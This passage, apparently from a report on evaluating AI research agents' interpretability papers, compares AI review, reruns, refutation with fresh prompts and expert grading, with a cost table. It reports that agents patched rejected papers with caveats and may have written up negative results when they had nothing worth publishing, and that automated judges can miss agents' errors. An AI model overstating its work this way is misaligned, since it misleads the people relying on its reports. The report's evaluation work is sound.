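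AI reviewers raised many of the criticisms that the human experts later made. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Finding a flaw is therefore of limited use if the agent won't start again. The study also doesn't show that the AI reviewer can recognise good work, because both papers were bad.

Nguyen's review also drew on his own work on the same problem, which no rerun could do. In his experience, the signals the agent tried don't work, so the agent's narrow negative result has some independent support, though its general conclusion does not.

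Even if an agent's papers deserved acceptance half the time, two papers would both be rejected a quarter of the time, although the grades here were far from borderline. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Requiring the agents to submit a paper may also have encouraged them to write up a negative result instead of admitting that they had nothing worth publishing. A second attempt at the detection question, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had many of the same problems.

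In the larger test by Lee and colleagues, which also used unpublished questions, none of the 135 papers met all the conditions that the scientists had set. This standard is strict, because missing one condition is enough to fail. Each paper took about 14 hours to produce and 28 minutes to grade, since an automated judge applied the conditions. Automated grading makes larger samples practical, but the judge may miss the same errors that the agents miss, which was less of a risk with Africa and Nguyen.

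### Cost and new data

| Check | Approximate cost | New data? |
|---|---|---|
| AI review of the paper alone | $0.30 for Litvak's best reviewer | No |
| Rerunning an agent's project | Usually under 30 minutes for MechEvalAgent, or 1 to 2.3 hours for a person | Only in the generalisation test |
| Refutation on the same dataset | A few more analyses | No |
| Refutation with fresh prompts | Writing and running the prompts | Yes |
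| Expert grading of an unpublished question | Up to $3,000 in model credits, plus computing and days of expert time | Yes, plus the experts' own results |

For most interpretability findings, the most worthwhile check is to test them on fresh prompts. This takes little more work than a rerun and can expose a lucky result, which rerunning the same code cannot. The rerun should still come first, because the refuter needs to know what the agent actually measured. Expert grading is too expensive for individual findings and is better suited to deciding what kinds of research to give agents.
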